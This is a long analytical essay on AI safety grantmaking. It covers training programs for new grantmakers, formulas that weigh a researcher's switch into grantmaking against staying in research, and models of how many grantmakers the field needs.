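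Other MATS streams offer smaller parts of the job. MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* describes a track, new in autumn 2026, for people who want to start or expand AI safety projects. One mentor lets fellows support grantmaking on subjects such as nuclear threats and AI-enabled influence campaigns. In another stream, staff from Halcyon, which makes investments and grants, have generalist fellows search a database of thousands of people for matches with the organizations Halcyon backs. This is good practice for finding founders but involves little judging of proposals.

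The Astra Fellowship lasts longer. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses many AI safety organizations, runs it. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, the 2026 program was due to run from September to February and pay $8,400 a month. Fellows were to have weekly meetings with a mentor and a separate research manager. In its announcement, Constellation promised more than 25 mentors for the stream and said many worked at grantmaking organizations such as CG. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists Claire Zabel of CG as a mentor.

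However, a fellow placed with a funder won't necessarily learn to make grants. Most Astra fellows do research on their mentor's priorities, and only some past projects have been linked to grantmaking. This research prepares them better for deciding what the field lacks than for investigating an organization. Constellation created the stream partly because employers told it that even graduates of established AI safety programs often lack strategic thinking and initiative, which active grantmakers need.

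Constellation says over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, but it doesn't say how many make grants. That cohort also came before the new stream, and many of its members might have found such jobs anyway.

### A course and a public training ground

People who can't leave their jobs for several months may soon have other options, including a course called AI Safety Grantmaking Fundamentals. In 2026 its organizer was still recruiting grantmakers to help write the curriculum, so there were no results to judge it by. A course could teach judgment as well as terminology if funders supplied old investigations with the names removed. Students could make their own decision, then read what the grantmaker decided and what happened next. They would get in an afternoon some of the feedback that a working grantmaker waits years for.

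Another option is grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that need money. The donor Anton Makiievskyi paid for its first round, which offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* names three reviewers: the researcher Gavin Leech, the trader and donor Marcus Abramovitch, and Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS. They were due to make final decisions by 28 July 2026.

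Anyone could join the platform and comment on applications, most of which were public. The organizers set aside $100,000 of the budget for the best commenters to give away. They hope people who write thoughtful reviews will go on to direct larger sums, and they have considered a formal training cohort. Grantees must post public updates every quarter, so commenters can compare their predictions with what happened.

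The platform can teach people to assess a plan but is much less useful for teaching them to assess its author. A former colleague won't describe an applicant's faults on a public page, and commenters may hesitate to criticize someone they could later work with. Commenters can also read other people's views before giving their own, so a newcomer's good comment may draw heavily on an expert's earlier one. The organizers considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for the first round.

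No organizer has reported that a funder hired a grantmaker through any of these four routes. Most of the programs are too new for this to count as a failure, but funders can't yet plan their hiring around them.

### A new fellowship or retrained grantmakers

The speakers at Inkhaven wanted a fellowship devoted entirely to grantmaking. Fellows would read a funder's internal documents, help mentors with their daily work and learn to write RFPs. One speaker argued that a fellowship can help people develop the skill, while CG's work trials mainly test whether they already have it.

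The CG stream in MATS would provide much of this, though at only one funder. A separate program could place fellows with several funders, so that they would see more than one approach and small funders could meet candidates they can't afford to search for. The speaker who proposed the fellowship had a personal interest in it, because he hoped to become a grantmaker himself, but his argument that trainees need access to private documents is sound.

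A commenter on the conversation suggested recruiting experienced grantmakers from related fields and teaching them about AI safety. Such grantmakers already know how to evaluate proposals, make decisions with poor information, explain those decisions and manage many grants at once. The commenter thought that teaching them the context would take less time than training a grantmaker from scratch.

Which approach is faster depends on how long the context takes to learn. One of the Inkhaven speakers thought newcomers needed several years of moving between fellowships to understand the field. If so, someone from a large foundation would be no quicker to train than a young researcher, and would probably cost more. But Levin had done only about a year of AI safety outreach when CG hired him, and Chaver learned much of her subject on the job. Their cases suggest that a capable person can learn enough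 to be useful within a year or two, although CG had picked them from many applicants.

The answer also depends on the kind of grant. One person replied to the commenter that retraining was reasonable, but that knowledge of AI safety matters more in active grantmaking. Someone who has spent ten years at a health or education foundation could soon handle renewals, budgets and checks on an organization's management. They could also assess training programs and conferences, which look much the same in every field. They would struggle to decide which interpretability agenda deserves a new institute. A fellow who has done safety research would judge that better, but might never have read an organization's accounts or seen one fail.

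Funders could therefore use both groups, perhaps in pairs. Mendel already works this way with generalist colleagues on large grants. Retrained grantmakers are the more neglected option, since AI safety funders seem to have hired very few people from other foundations. A funder could hire two or three of them on one-year contracts and compare their renewals with those of its junior staff.

### From small grants to larger budgets

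Giving new grantmakers a small budget and increasing it if they do well seems like a safe way to train them. A mistake with $10,000 wastes little, but the newcomer still has to make a real decision. After twenty small grants, a funder can see how clearly someone reasons, how fast they reply, whether they can turn people down, and whether they find good applicants whom others missed.

The results of those grants are much weaker evidence. Suppose one newcomer picks projects that succeed 50% of the time and another picks projects that succeed 65% of the time, a large difference in skill. If each makes 20 grants, the weaker newcomer still has about a one-in-five chance of having at least as many successes as the stronger one. Even 20 grants each is optimistic. grantmaking.ai set aside $100,000 for several commenters to share, which would pay for a total of 20 grants of $5,000 or two of $50,000.

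Counting successes also misses the rare grants that matter most. If one small grant in 50 grows into an important institution, a grantmaker with average judgment who makes 20 grants has about a two-in-three chance of funding none. A funder that promoted people on results alone would mostly reward luck, or teach newcomers to choose safe projects. It would learn more from what grantmakers wrote before each grant, especially if they gave probabilities and recorded their views before seeing anyone else's.

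Small grants also require different judgments from large ones. A $20,000 grant to one researcher depends mainly on that person and their idea, while a $20 million renewal depends on an organization's managers, its board, how fast it can grow and how much it would lose if the funder said no. Large funders may already have turned down some of the people who seek small grants elsewhere, and 80,000 Hours warns that part of the job is to work out whether those funders had good reasons. Someone who is good at assessing small grants may still be poor at persuading a successful founder to change careers.

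People can practice spotting gaps without a budget by writing project proposals. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, and the writer doesn't have to run the project. A funder could review a candidate's proposal alongside their small grants, then let them share responsibility for a larger grant. At CG, that shared responsibility can come early, as it did for Mendel.

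### The time that trainees take from managers

Experienced grantmakers are already short of time, and most of these plans would take up more of it. Suppose a mentor spends five hours a week on a fellow for ten weeks, and CG hires one fellow in three. Each hire would then take 150 hours of mentoring, or almost four working weeks. That is little time to spend on someone who stays for several years, and fellows do useful work in return. But mentors have to spend that time up front, when they could be making grants or training people CG has already hired. A fellowship would also bring CG more early-career people, who would need managers.

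Courses and public comments use less of this time because one expert can teach many people. Retraining experienced grantmakers from other fields may save even more, because only grantmakers can teach someone to make grants, but many other people can teach the basics of AI safety. BlueDot Impact already runs courses on those basics. An experienced grantmaker who had taken one could start on the renewals that Muehlhauser says are waiting in CG's queue, and learn the rest of the field from the grantees.

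## Whether a strong researcher does more good as a grantmaker

A safety researcher who could get a grantmaking job has to decide whether to give up research for it. Most of the grantmakers who have written about this choice want more researchers to switch. Their argument can be written as a simple formula, and its result depends mostly on how much harm a delay in spending does.

### The argument for switching

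Hazell suggests imagining a year spent with $10 million to $30 million in grant money, coming up with projects, vetting founders and publishing requests for proposals. He would then compare what that year achieves, beyond what would have happened anyway, with what one researcher or policy specialist would achieve in the same time. He doesn't think the answer is always obvious, and he believes most people in AI safety should do direct work. But he thinks people give grantmaking too little weight, especially if they have technical skills and are mainly considering technical research.

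Mendel argues that if a candidate declines a job at CG, it would go unfilled, and he estimates that tens of millions of dollars would then fail to reach excellent projects. In most professions, the runner-up would take the job, and the employer would lose only the difference between the two candidates. Mendel told applicants who wanted the job only because it might otherwise stay empty that they could say so, and CG would let them know if it found enough other good people.

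In a comment on Mendel's essay, a CG colleague wrote that Mendel had obviously achieved far more for alignment theory and interpretability than he would have by working on them directly. Mendel had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom, the colleague said, wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. This testimony is unusually relevant because it compares two careers for the same person, though the colleague saw only one of them and was also urging readers to apply.

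### The Theorem grant

Mendel's main example is a grant to Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal. Gross had asked for $10,000, and Mendel gave the pair $1 million instead of simply approving the request.

The company they founded, Theorem, has since raised $6 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*. It uses AI to write the proofs that verification requires, which used to take highly trained engineers years. One customer had a 1,500-page specification and an old program full of bugs. Theorem produced 16,000 lines of replacement code, which the customer put into use without anyone reading it through. Gross also says the company's methods caught a bug that testing at Anthropic had missed. These accounts come from the company itself, which had only four employees at the time.

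It's hard to say how much of this would have happened without Mendel. Gross had already spent years on the subject, including doctoral work at MIT on verified code that now helps secure internet connections. Investors were also interested in the field, and in March 2026 another company, Axiom, raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe*, 2026). Someone with Gross's background might have found commercial backing a year or two later. If so, the grant's value depends on how much good came from starting the work earlier.

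The grant still looks like a good use of Mendel's time. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, $1 million pays for four years of research, and arranging the grant took Mendel only part of a year. But he chose this example from dozens, and few of the others can have grown a hundredfold.

### A formula for the choice

The comparison needs five quantities:

- M is the money the grantmaker directs in a year.
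- c is the share of that money that would otherwise have waited.
- d is the share of its value that money loses by waiting.
- k is the cost of one year of work by a marginal funded researcher, meaning the last one the funder would choose to pay for.
- r is the candidate's own research output, as a multiple of that marginal researcher's.

Grantmaking does more good than research if

M × c × d / k > r

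The left side converts the benefit of spending money sooner into years of research. Suppose M is $30 million and k is $250,000. If half the money would otherwise wait and lose a fifth of its value (c = 0.5, d = 0.2), the grantmaker adds the equivalent of 12 researchers. Few people could be confident that their own research is worth more than that. If only a fifth of the money would wait and it would lose a tenth of its value (c = 0.2, d = 0.1), the grantmaker adds the equivalent of 2.4 researchers, and many strong researchers should stay in research.

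The value of k is a guess, and it is probably too low for experienced people. Y Combinator's *Jobs at Theorem* lists pay of $150,000 to $250,000 for roles open to new graduates and $300,000 to $500,000 for roles that require at least three years of experience. Employers also pay overheads. A commenter in an older forum discussion, *Quant model for AI safety donations*, points out that the research institute MIRI planned to spend only about half of its 2019 budget on research staff. If that is typical, $250,000 covers a researcher who earns $125,000, and a researcher who earns $300,000 costs $600,000, which would lower the two results to 5 and 1.

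80,000 Hours is more optimistic, claiming that a few million dollars can fund dozens of people for multiple years. That implies a cost of roughly $100,000 per person per year or less, which would raise the results to 30 and 6. This cost is plausible for fellows and students, but they usually produce less than an experienced researcher, so a lower k comes with a higher r, which cancels much of the apparent gain.

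The $30 million is also generous, at least as an average. *AI safety funder bulletin*, which compares funders' budgets and staff, lists CG with 70 full-time staff in AI safety and $1 billion in expected giving in 2026, or about $14 million per person. Longview has 13 staff and expects to give $350 million, or about $27 million per person. Some of these people may not make grants. With M at $14 million, the results are 5.6 and 1.1.

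### Better grants, and work that would have happened anyway

In the formula, a new grantmaker chooses grants exactly as well as anyone else would, but a strong researcher might choose better. Let q be the improvement, as a share of an ordinary grant's value. This improvement applies to all of M, including money that would have gone out on time, while the benefit of speed applies only to money that would have been delayed.

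The formula also assumes that none of the grantees would have done safety work without the grant. In fact, some of them would have found another funder or joined an AI company's safety team. Let a be the share of the funded work that is truly additional. The grantmaker then adds

(M / k) × a × (c × d + q)

The table keeps M at $30 million and k at $250,000, so M / k is 120. The results are in years of work by a marginal researcher.

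| Assumption | c = 0.5, d = 0.2 | c = 0.2, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula (a = 1, q = 0) | 12 | 2.4 |
| Half the work would have happened anyway (a = 0.5) | 6 | 1.2 |
| Grants are 5% better (q = 0.05) | 18 | 8.4 |
| Grants are 5% worse (q = −0.05) | 6 | −3.6 |
| Half the work is additional and grants are 5% better | 9 | 4.2 |

When little money is waiting, good judgment matters much more than speed. In the right-hand column, the whole benefit disappears if a grantmaker's choices are 2% worse than those of the people who would otherwise spend the money. No funder can measure a difference of 2% or even 5% in grant quality, so the most important number in this comparison is unknown.

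Mendel's colleague gives some reason to think that q is positive for a specialist who joins a team without one, though it is probably smaller for the next specialist in the same subject. A researcher considering CG should therefore ask who already covers their field.

The value of *a* varies from grant to grant. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (CG) who commented under Muehlhauser's appeal said that drawing new people into the field is one of the funder's highest priorities. When a grant does that, *a* is high. It is lower for grants that expand established groups. CG reports that Mendel and Matt MacDermott recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety organization. Redwood's researchers already worked on safety and CG already funded them, so the grantmakers can take credit mainly for the growth.

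New grantmakers also need supervision. If supervising one delays $3 million of a manager's own grants, as in the earlier example of a weaker hire, the loss is 2.4 researcher-years when d is 0.2 and 1.2 when d is 0.1. In the less favorable case, that is half the original benefit. But research may also lose less than r, because the researcher's old employer can hire someone else. If the replacement is 70% as good, research loses 30% of r.

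### What a year's delay costs

Appeals for grantmakers tend to cite the full sum a new hire would direct, but as Muehlhauser acknowledges, most of that money would otherwise just have been granted later. In the more favorable of the two cases above, moving $30 million is therefore worth $3 million.

Hazell offers evidence that a shortage of grantmakers' time does hold up some funding. At CG, he regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals rejected or left in the queue too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. When Mendel's team tripled in size, its grants roughly tripled, from $40 million to more than $140 million, with no drop in quality that the team could see. This suggests that the extra staff were finding new projects of the same standard. But the more CG's existing staff can spend by making larger grants, the smaller c becomes.

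How much a delay matters also depends on the grant. A renewal that comes six months late may barely affect an established organization with savings, but the two researchers in Catherine Brewer's example would probably have taken their other job offers if they had had to wait. Even then, the funder keeps its money, so the loss is the difference in value between the project that died and the best one it can fund instead.

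But delays can last longer than a year. If a post stays empty for three years and money loses 20% of its value each year, a delayed dollar loses 49% of its value, and the result rises from 12 to 29.

Hazell also thinks donors will give more if skilled people can find and vet projects for them, which could matter even more. Money that would otherwise never have reached AI safety counts in full, without the discount for money that merely arrived early. If 5% of the $30 million were new money, it would pay for six researcher-years, more than twice the original result in the less favorable case. He gives no example of a donor who held back for lack of grantmakers, but a candidate could ask a funder for one. The claim is most plausible at places like Longview that advise many donors, and less so where a single foundation has already set its budget.

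### Unequal researchers

A few researchers produce much more of value than the rest. The organizer of the planned grantmaking course argued under Muehlhauser's appeal that this favors switching to grantmaking, and that many researchers would do more good by giving tens of millions of dollars to others than by writing another paper.

That holds for most researchers but may not hold for the best. Suppose one person in a group of ten produces half of the group's valuable work. That person then produces nine times as much as the average of the other nine, so r is 9. Grantmaking does more good than their research in the case that gives 12, and less in the case that gives 2.4. It also does less good in the first case if half of the funded work would have happened anyway. For one of the other nine, r is 1, and grantmaking does more good in almost every version of the calculation, provided they are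 good at it.

If a grantmaker found someone as productive as the best researcher and brought them into the field, that grant would be worth nine ordinary ones. But the most productive safety researchers are easy to notice and probably have plenty of funding already. An unknown student who might join them is much harder to spot, and research on peer review suggests that even experts have trouble ranking strong proposals. Extra money will therefore probably go mostly to people near the margin, as the formula assumes.

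Funders therefore face a tradeoff, because they want people with the ability to succeed in research, but the most successful researchers have the most to give up. The ideal recruit understands research as well as a top researcher but produces less of it. Such people may be common, since judging which of ten ideas deserves money doesn't require the patience to spend two years on one of them.

### How much is known about active grantmaking

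A researcher who joins Muehlhauser's team would probably spend much of their time on strategy and new organizations. This work moves less money, so its value comes mainly from q. Suppose a grantmaker spends most of a year starting one organization with a budget of $2 million, enough for eight researcher-years. If the organization does twice as much good per dollar as CG's usual grants, the gain is worth another eight researcher-years. If it does the same good per dollar, the grantmaker has added almost nothing, because the $2 million would have done as much good elsewhere.

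Muehlhauser reports "strong success" with this approach and says much of it came from people outside Coefficient Giving's immediate networks who built large new grantees. He doesn't name them. Hazell can't publish his best examples either, and he advises anyone whose decision depends on this to ask grantmakers directly. That is good advice because a funder can tell a serious candidate things it won't publish. Some of the difficulty in showing results is unrelated to secrecy. Alexander Berger wrote in CG's 2025 letter that he had struggled for years to summarize its track record crisply.

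Manifund gives budgets to part-time grantmakers, whom it calls regrantors, and *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists what it considers its biggest successes. One is a $143,000 grant that four regrantors made in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, which then received $160 million from CG. Treating the grant like an early stake in a startup, Manifund values it at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total.

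This comparison shows that the regrantors noticed a group that CG later valued. It doesn't show that either grant reduced risk, because the $7.6 million is calculated from what another funder paid, not from anything Timaeus discovered. If CG overestimated Resolution's value, the regrantors were less successful than that figure suggests.

A much smaller grant on the list is easier to assess. Rob Long, who researches AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask AI companies for the modest help he needed to study it in their models. A regrantor gave him $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". A grantmaker would probably rarely achieve as much by spending five weeks on their own research.

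Both stories come from an organization that was raising money and had picked its best results. The people who made the grants also had other jobs, so the stories are better evidence for the value of good judgment than for leaving research.

Aaron Scher doubts active grantmaking partly because, in his experience, most attempts to build up a field are very hard, and he expects this kind to be hard too. He wondered whether CG should put more effort into ordinary field-building instead. Someone who replied listed several possible successes, including some nonprofit research organizations with a single technical goal, but agreed that the overall picture was unclear.

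CG could clear up some of the confusion by publishing a list of every organization it tried to start in a single year, such as 2024, including attempts where the founder dropped out or CG found nobody. Without the failures, readers can learn that active grantmaking sometimes works, but they can't estimate what it achieves in a typical year.

### Founding an organization instead

A person who can spot a missing organization might do better to start it than to look for someone else to do so. Buhl, who has done some incubator work, suggested as a rule of thumb that founding one thing usually beats getting other people to found a couple of things. A vision is hard to pass on, and anyone talented enough to carry it out is probably already doing something just as good.

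Hazell partly agrees. He thinks founding and scaling very ambitious organizations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking, and that someone who could either start one or take a senior job at a funder like CG might find the choice close. CG encourages some researchers to start organizations. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start ambitious AI safety projects, and it thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting such projects.

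Ryan Kidd of MATS goes further in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He argues that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who build organizations, which drives potential founders away and slows the growth of research groups. He calls many of his claims "hot takes" and acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder himself. In response to the objection that great founders succeed without help, he accepts that many do but points to the startups that came out of Y Combinator. The objection also applies to grantmaking, because funders achieve less if the best founders don't need help.

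A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* wanted many more people to start organizations but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. The commenter thought the most obvious founders in AI safety were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. These companies also develop the technology that worries the field, so a founder can have an enormous effect while people disagree about whether it was good.

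A rough calculation puts founding an organization between the two grantmaking cases. Suppose a founder has an even chance of building a team of ten, and half of the team's work would not have happened otherwise. The expected gain is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 researcher-years for each year the team operates. With the same discount for work that would have happened anyway, the grantmaking cases give 6 and 1.2. A founder who could build a team of fifty should clearly start the organization, but someone who would dread managing ten people should not, and may prefer to help another founder as a grantmaker.

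Grantmaking can also lead to direct work. 80,000 Hours found that grantmakers keep noticing gaps they could fill themselves if they were willing to change jobs. Several told its reviewer they found this stressful, but a few years at a funder could be a good way to find out what project to start.

### Personal fit and the way back to research

M, c and q depend on whether the person enjoys the work enough to do it well, though the calculation treats them as the same for everyone. Mendel expected to miss research and was surprised by how much he liked grantmaking. He still spends a decent part of his time on technical questions, mostly talking to top researchers, and finds that discussing strategy with them satisfies much of the same curiosity. He also likes seeing the results, such as meeting people at conferences who wouldn't be there without his grants.

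He also gave something up, since he has no plans to publish papers under his own name. Hazell notes that researchers earn credit for work that others can read and evaluate, while even a grantmaker's peers may never hear about an excellent grant. Some people 80,000 Hours interviewed came to miss work with more direct results. Others regretted grants that had done harm, such as one for advocacy that caused a political backlash. A researcher who needs visible progress to stay motivated could easily become a mediocre grantmaker, which would make q negative.

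Going back to research also has drawbacks. A former grantmaker has few publications from those years and can't describe much of what they did. 80,000 Hours warns that experience in the job may not help people find work outside AI safety. Within the field, they would have excellent contacts and a broad view of which research directions look promising, but perhaps not the technical skills to pursue one immediately. Leaving a funder for more direct work is possible, as Dewey and Olsson did.

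Suppose a researcher makes grants for two years and then needs six months to catch up. They give up two and a half years of research for two years of grantmaking, so each year of grants has to be worth 1.25 times r. For the researcher who is worth nine others, the threshold rises from 9 to just over 11, close to the 12 in the favorable case. The loss is smaller for someone early in their career, who has less expertise that can go stale, and larger for someone in the middle of a productive project.

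### If AI can do some of the research

All of this assumes that a year of human research will keep its value, which may not be true for long. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on a common task in alignment research. The agents had to propose training methods and data that would improve a model's behavior on several safety benchmarks at once without losing much of its general ability.

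The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The agents' best methods reduced the failures significantly. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, to audits of longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents like these may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

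The finding applies only to failures that researchers already know how to measure, because the agents need a score they can try to improve. Somebody first had to notice that models flatter their users, define what counts as flattery and build a test for it. The study also gave the agents human ideas only at the start. A good researcher who revised the plan as results came in might have helped more.

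Even so, the results are bad news for some research careers. If agents can improve scores on known failures, r will fall for people who mostly do that, giving them more reason to consider grantmaking. It should fall less, and might rise, for people who discover new failures or work on questions without a benchmark. Funders would also especially like to hire these people, because they can recognize important research whose success can't yet be measured.

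Cheaper research would also change what grants can buy. CG already encourages grantees to ask for more computing power, and if AI agents can do as much as a human researcher for less money, k falls and each dollar buys more research. But AI companies can run the same agents on their own models, so more of this work may happen without grants, which would lower a.

The effect on d could be the largest. If the same research costs 30% less in a year, money held until then will buy 43% more of it. Waiting then does harm only if research done a year later is worth less than 70% as much as research done today. At the 20% loss assumed in the favorable case, the delay would produce a small gain, and speed alone would no longer be a reason to leave research. Someone who expects transformative AI within two or three years would estimate a much higher loss, since findings that come too late to affect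 how companies build it may be worth very little.

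## How many grantmakers the field needs

A researcher who compares a year of grantmaking with a year of research can treat the rest of the field as fixed, but that assumption fails once many people make the same choice. Each researcher who becomes a grantmaker leaves one fewer person to fund, so each switch is worth a little less than the one before. At some point, the field would do better if grantmakers went back to research.

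### Counting workers per grantmaker

Austin, a commenter on Hazell's essay, guessed that about 1,000 people do direct AI safety work full-time. That is about 20 workers per grantmaker if there are about 50 grantmakers, a number near the middle of Hazell's rough headcount. Austin didn't claim to know whether 20 was too many or too few.

Marcus Abramovitch, the donor who helped review applications for grantmaking.ai, did a similar calculation under Muehlhauser's appeal and doubted that the field needs many more grantmakers. He started from a count of roughly 400 people in the field in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025. Assuming the same growth rate since then, he estimated about 1,400 for May 2026, or 28 workers per grantmaker.

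Abramovitch thought 28 people per grantmaker was a light load. If an average organization has ten staff, a figure he got by asking Claude, then 28 people make up about three organizations, and he expected a grantmaker to handle far more than three grants. Renewals for established groups such as MATS should also need less review. And many of the 1,400 people work for AI companies, startups or governments, which don't need a grantmaker to fund them. If half of the 1,400 work in such places, the ratio falls to 14.

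Both ratios are very uncertain. Dividing 1,000 to 1,400 workers by Hazell's range of 30 to 60 grantmakers gives 17 to 47 workers per grantmaker, and dividing by his wider count of 70 to 90 people gives 11 to 20.

A CG grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, replied that 1,400 was probably too low because the original count missed some company staff and academics. This does little to answer Abramovitch, since the missing company staff don't need grants either.

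The grantmaker's other, stronger objection is that much of CG's work aims to bring new people into the field, so it is better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work on AI safety if funded. Hazell had similarly told Austin that the number of direct workers depends on how many grantmakers there are. The CG grantmaker added that some renewals take time for good reason. Abbey Chaver, for example, worked closely with the grantee Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing security problems, which Heron's new programs address.

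Abramovitch wasn't persuaded. He wrote that if the field had one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do direct work, so the ratio must be informative. He thought the pool of people who could work on safety if funded was a poor measure because it might include nearly everyone. He added that if CG has more money than good projects, perhaps its grantmakers should run some themselves.

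A ratio can rule out absurd extremes, but 28 people per grantmaker is nowhere near one. Whether it is too high depends on how long each grant takes. A grantmaker could support 28 people by renewing three grants, or might have to investigate 28 individuals who each want six months of funding.

Other fields offer only a rough comparison. Austin suggested looking at venture capital. Another commenter thought AI safety had fewer grantmakers per specialist than fields like space technology, where applications run to 75 pages, or government programs that fund fewer than 5% of applicants and impose painful audits. Neither gave staffing figures, and a government agency may need extra staff for paperwork that AI safety funders can avoid.

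### A simple model of the tradeoff

Economists often describe how two kinds of worker combine with a production function, a formula that turns the number of each into total output. A simple one for this case is

Y = G^a × R^(1−a)

Here Y is the amount of useful safety work, G is the number of grantmakers and R is the number of researchers, which for simplicity includes everyone else doing direct work. The exponent a, which is unrelated to the a in the earlier career calculation, measures how much output depends on grantmakers. If a is 0.1, then 10% more grantmakers, with the same number of researchers, produce about 1% more useful work.

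One more grantmaker raises output by about aY/G, and one more researcher raises it by about (1 − a)Y/R. Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a grantmaker in researchers:

a/(1 − a) × R/G

When this number is above 1, the field gains if a researcher becomes a grantmaker. Output is highest when the share of grantmakers in the total workforce equals *a*. The last column applies that share to a field of 1,450 people.

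| a | Value of one more grantmaker at 28 to 1 | Value at 20 to 1 | Best number of grantmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.57 researchers | 0.41 researchers | 29 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 145 |

At 28 to 1, the break-even value of a is 1/29, or about 0.034. Even if two people agree on every headcount, one who thinks a is 0.1 should want almost three times as many grantmakers, while one who thinks it is 0.02 should want some of the current ones to leave. If only half of the 1,400 workers depend on grants, the values at 28 to 1 halve, to 1.6 researchers when a is 0.1 and 0.29 when it is 0.02.

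The gains from getting the number exactly right are small. If a is 0.1, moving 95 researchers into grantmaking raises total output by only about 4%, and the first 30 account for almost two-thirds of that gain. So a funder that believes a is high doesn't have to aim for 145 immediately. It could hire a few dozen, then check whether the newest ones are still finding good grants that nobody else had time for.

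The model also assumes that every new grantmaker comes out of research and that nobody else enters the field. Hiring someone from a health foundation takes no researcher away from AI safety, so the hire only has to be worth the salary and the manager's time. A grantmaker who recruits outsiders adds to R. Even if a is 0.02, the field gains overall if every two researchers who switch to grantmaking bring in one equally good researcher who would otherwise never have joined. This is the CG grantmaker's objection in numbers, and it is a good one if CG does bring in people at that rate.

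Commenting on Muehlhauser's appeal, Aaron Scher wondered whether CG has an internal production function that relates applicants, money and grantmakers to impact. He thought that without one, outsiders should be skeptical when funders say they need more staff, since almost everyone thinks they need more capacity.

The hardest part of estimating a is measuring useful safety work, but funders could collect data that would narrow the range. They could record how many hours each grant takes, separately for renewals, new applications and new organizations. They could also list the good proposals they reject or delay because no one has time to review them. If that list shrinks quickly as a team grows, extra grantmakers will soon have little to add. Funders could also compare subfields that gained a specialist grantmaker with similar ones that didn't, counting how many people entered each and asking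 independent researchers to judge those people's work. Dollars granted per employee would be a poor substitute, because a team can double that figure by making larger grants.

### When more grantmakers help

Scher asked when a funder would *not* want more grantmakers. He described four situations, which differ in how much money there is and how many strong applicants want it. The table gives his tentative view of each.

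| | Few strong applicants | Many strong applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Grantmakers should do direct work and perhaps raise funds | Grantmakers matter for choosing who gets the money, but the field may not need many |
| Plenty of money | Unclear; perhaps funders should stop hiring and their staff should do direct work | A fairly low bar works well, though more grantmakers could handle the volume and screen out harmful projects |

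Jay K replied that Scher made it sound too easy to spend a lot of money on many good applicants. Donors restrict what their money can support, and some grants could damage the donor's reputation. Legal and administrative work also grows with the number of grants, whatever their size, and grants to individuals or to people abroad can add hidden costs. A funder with 500 good applicants would need more staff even if it wanted to approve them all, though some of the new staff could be lawyers and administrators instead of grantmakers.

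Scher believes the field today has lots of money and few strong applicants. Jay K thought strong applicants might be more common, depending partly on how useful one thinks it is to build many overlapping defenses against AI risks. The answer probably varies by type of project. Hazell saw proposals waiting at CG, which suggests some areas had more good applications than staff could handle. But Muehlhauser's team moved toward active grantmaking because it hadn't received good applications for many of the gaps it wanted to fill.

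When money is plentiful and strong applicants are scarce, extra grantmakers could be either most or least useful, depending on whether they can create good projects. If they can, each one starts work that would not otherwise exist, with money that has no better use. They would achieve less if money were scarce, because every new project would take funds from an existing one, and the gain would be only the difference in value between the two. If grantmakers can't create good projects, more of them will compete to evaluate the same few proposals. They may also start funding weak ones to justify their jobs, and most would do more good as researchers.

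Whether active grantmaking works therefore matters more for the number of hires than any ratio does, as Scher himself concluded.

### Money is growing faster than grantmakers

Austin wondered whether the field was training enough grantmakers if its funding was tripling every year. Hazell replied that the money available for AI safety seemed to be growing quite a bit faster than the number of people to direct it. CG's program staff for catastrophic risks, he said, had only doubled between 2019 and 2022. From a quick look at old staff lists, he estimated that their number grew by a further factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025. That is about 26% to 36% a year. If funding tripled in a year while staff grew by 30%, each grantmaker would have to direct about 2.3 times as much money.

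The shortage looks less severe when measured in people rather than money. The estimates behind Abramovitch's ratio imply that the safety workforce grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, only slightly faster than CG's program staff. So the number of workers per grantmaker may have barely changed while the money per grantmaker rose steeply.

80,000 Hours says the field will need dozens of new grantmakers even if annual giving only doubles from its 2026 level. It also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could eventually give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes combined. If 5% of that went to AI safety and each grantmaker directed $20 million a year, the field would need roughly 90 to 250 people just to handle that money.

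The number of grantmakers the field needs depends heavily on what the money pays for. Suppose donors provide another $1 billion a year. If funders spend it all on large renewals, and each grantmaker can move $50 million a year, they need only 20 more people. Now suppose half goes to new organizations with budgets of $2 million each, and one grantmaker can start two or three a year, which moves about $5 million. Funders then need 10 more people for the renewals and 100 for the new organizations.

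They would also need founders for 250 organizations a year. Muehlhauser says CG wants to see "dozens" of new projects, so this plan would run out of good ideas, and probably of founders, long before it spent the money.

### If founders are the scarcer input

Muehlhauser accepts that a lack of founders also limits active grantmaking, but argues that grantmakers can find more by searching longer. If a grantmaker can recruit founders for two projects a year, starting 36 projects takes 18 grantmaker-years. If they can manage only one project every two years, it takes 72. A shortage of founders therefore increases the number of grantmakers needed, until further searching finds nobody suitable. At that point, a grantmaker who could run an organization should consider starting one.

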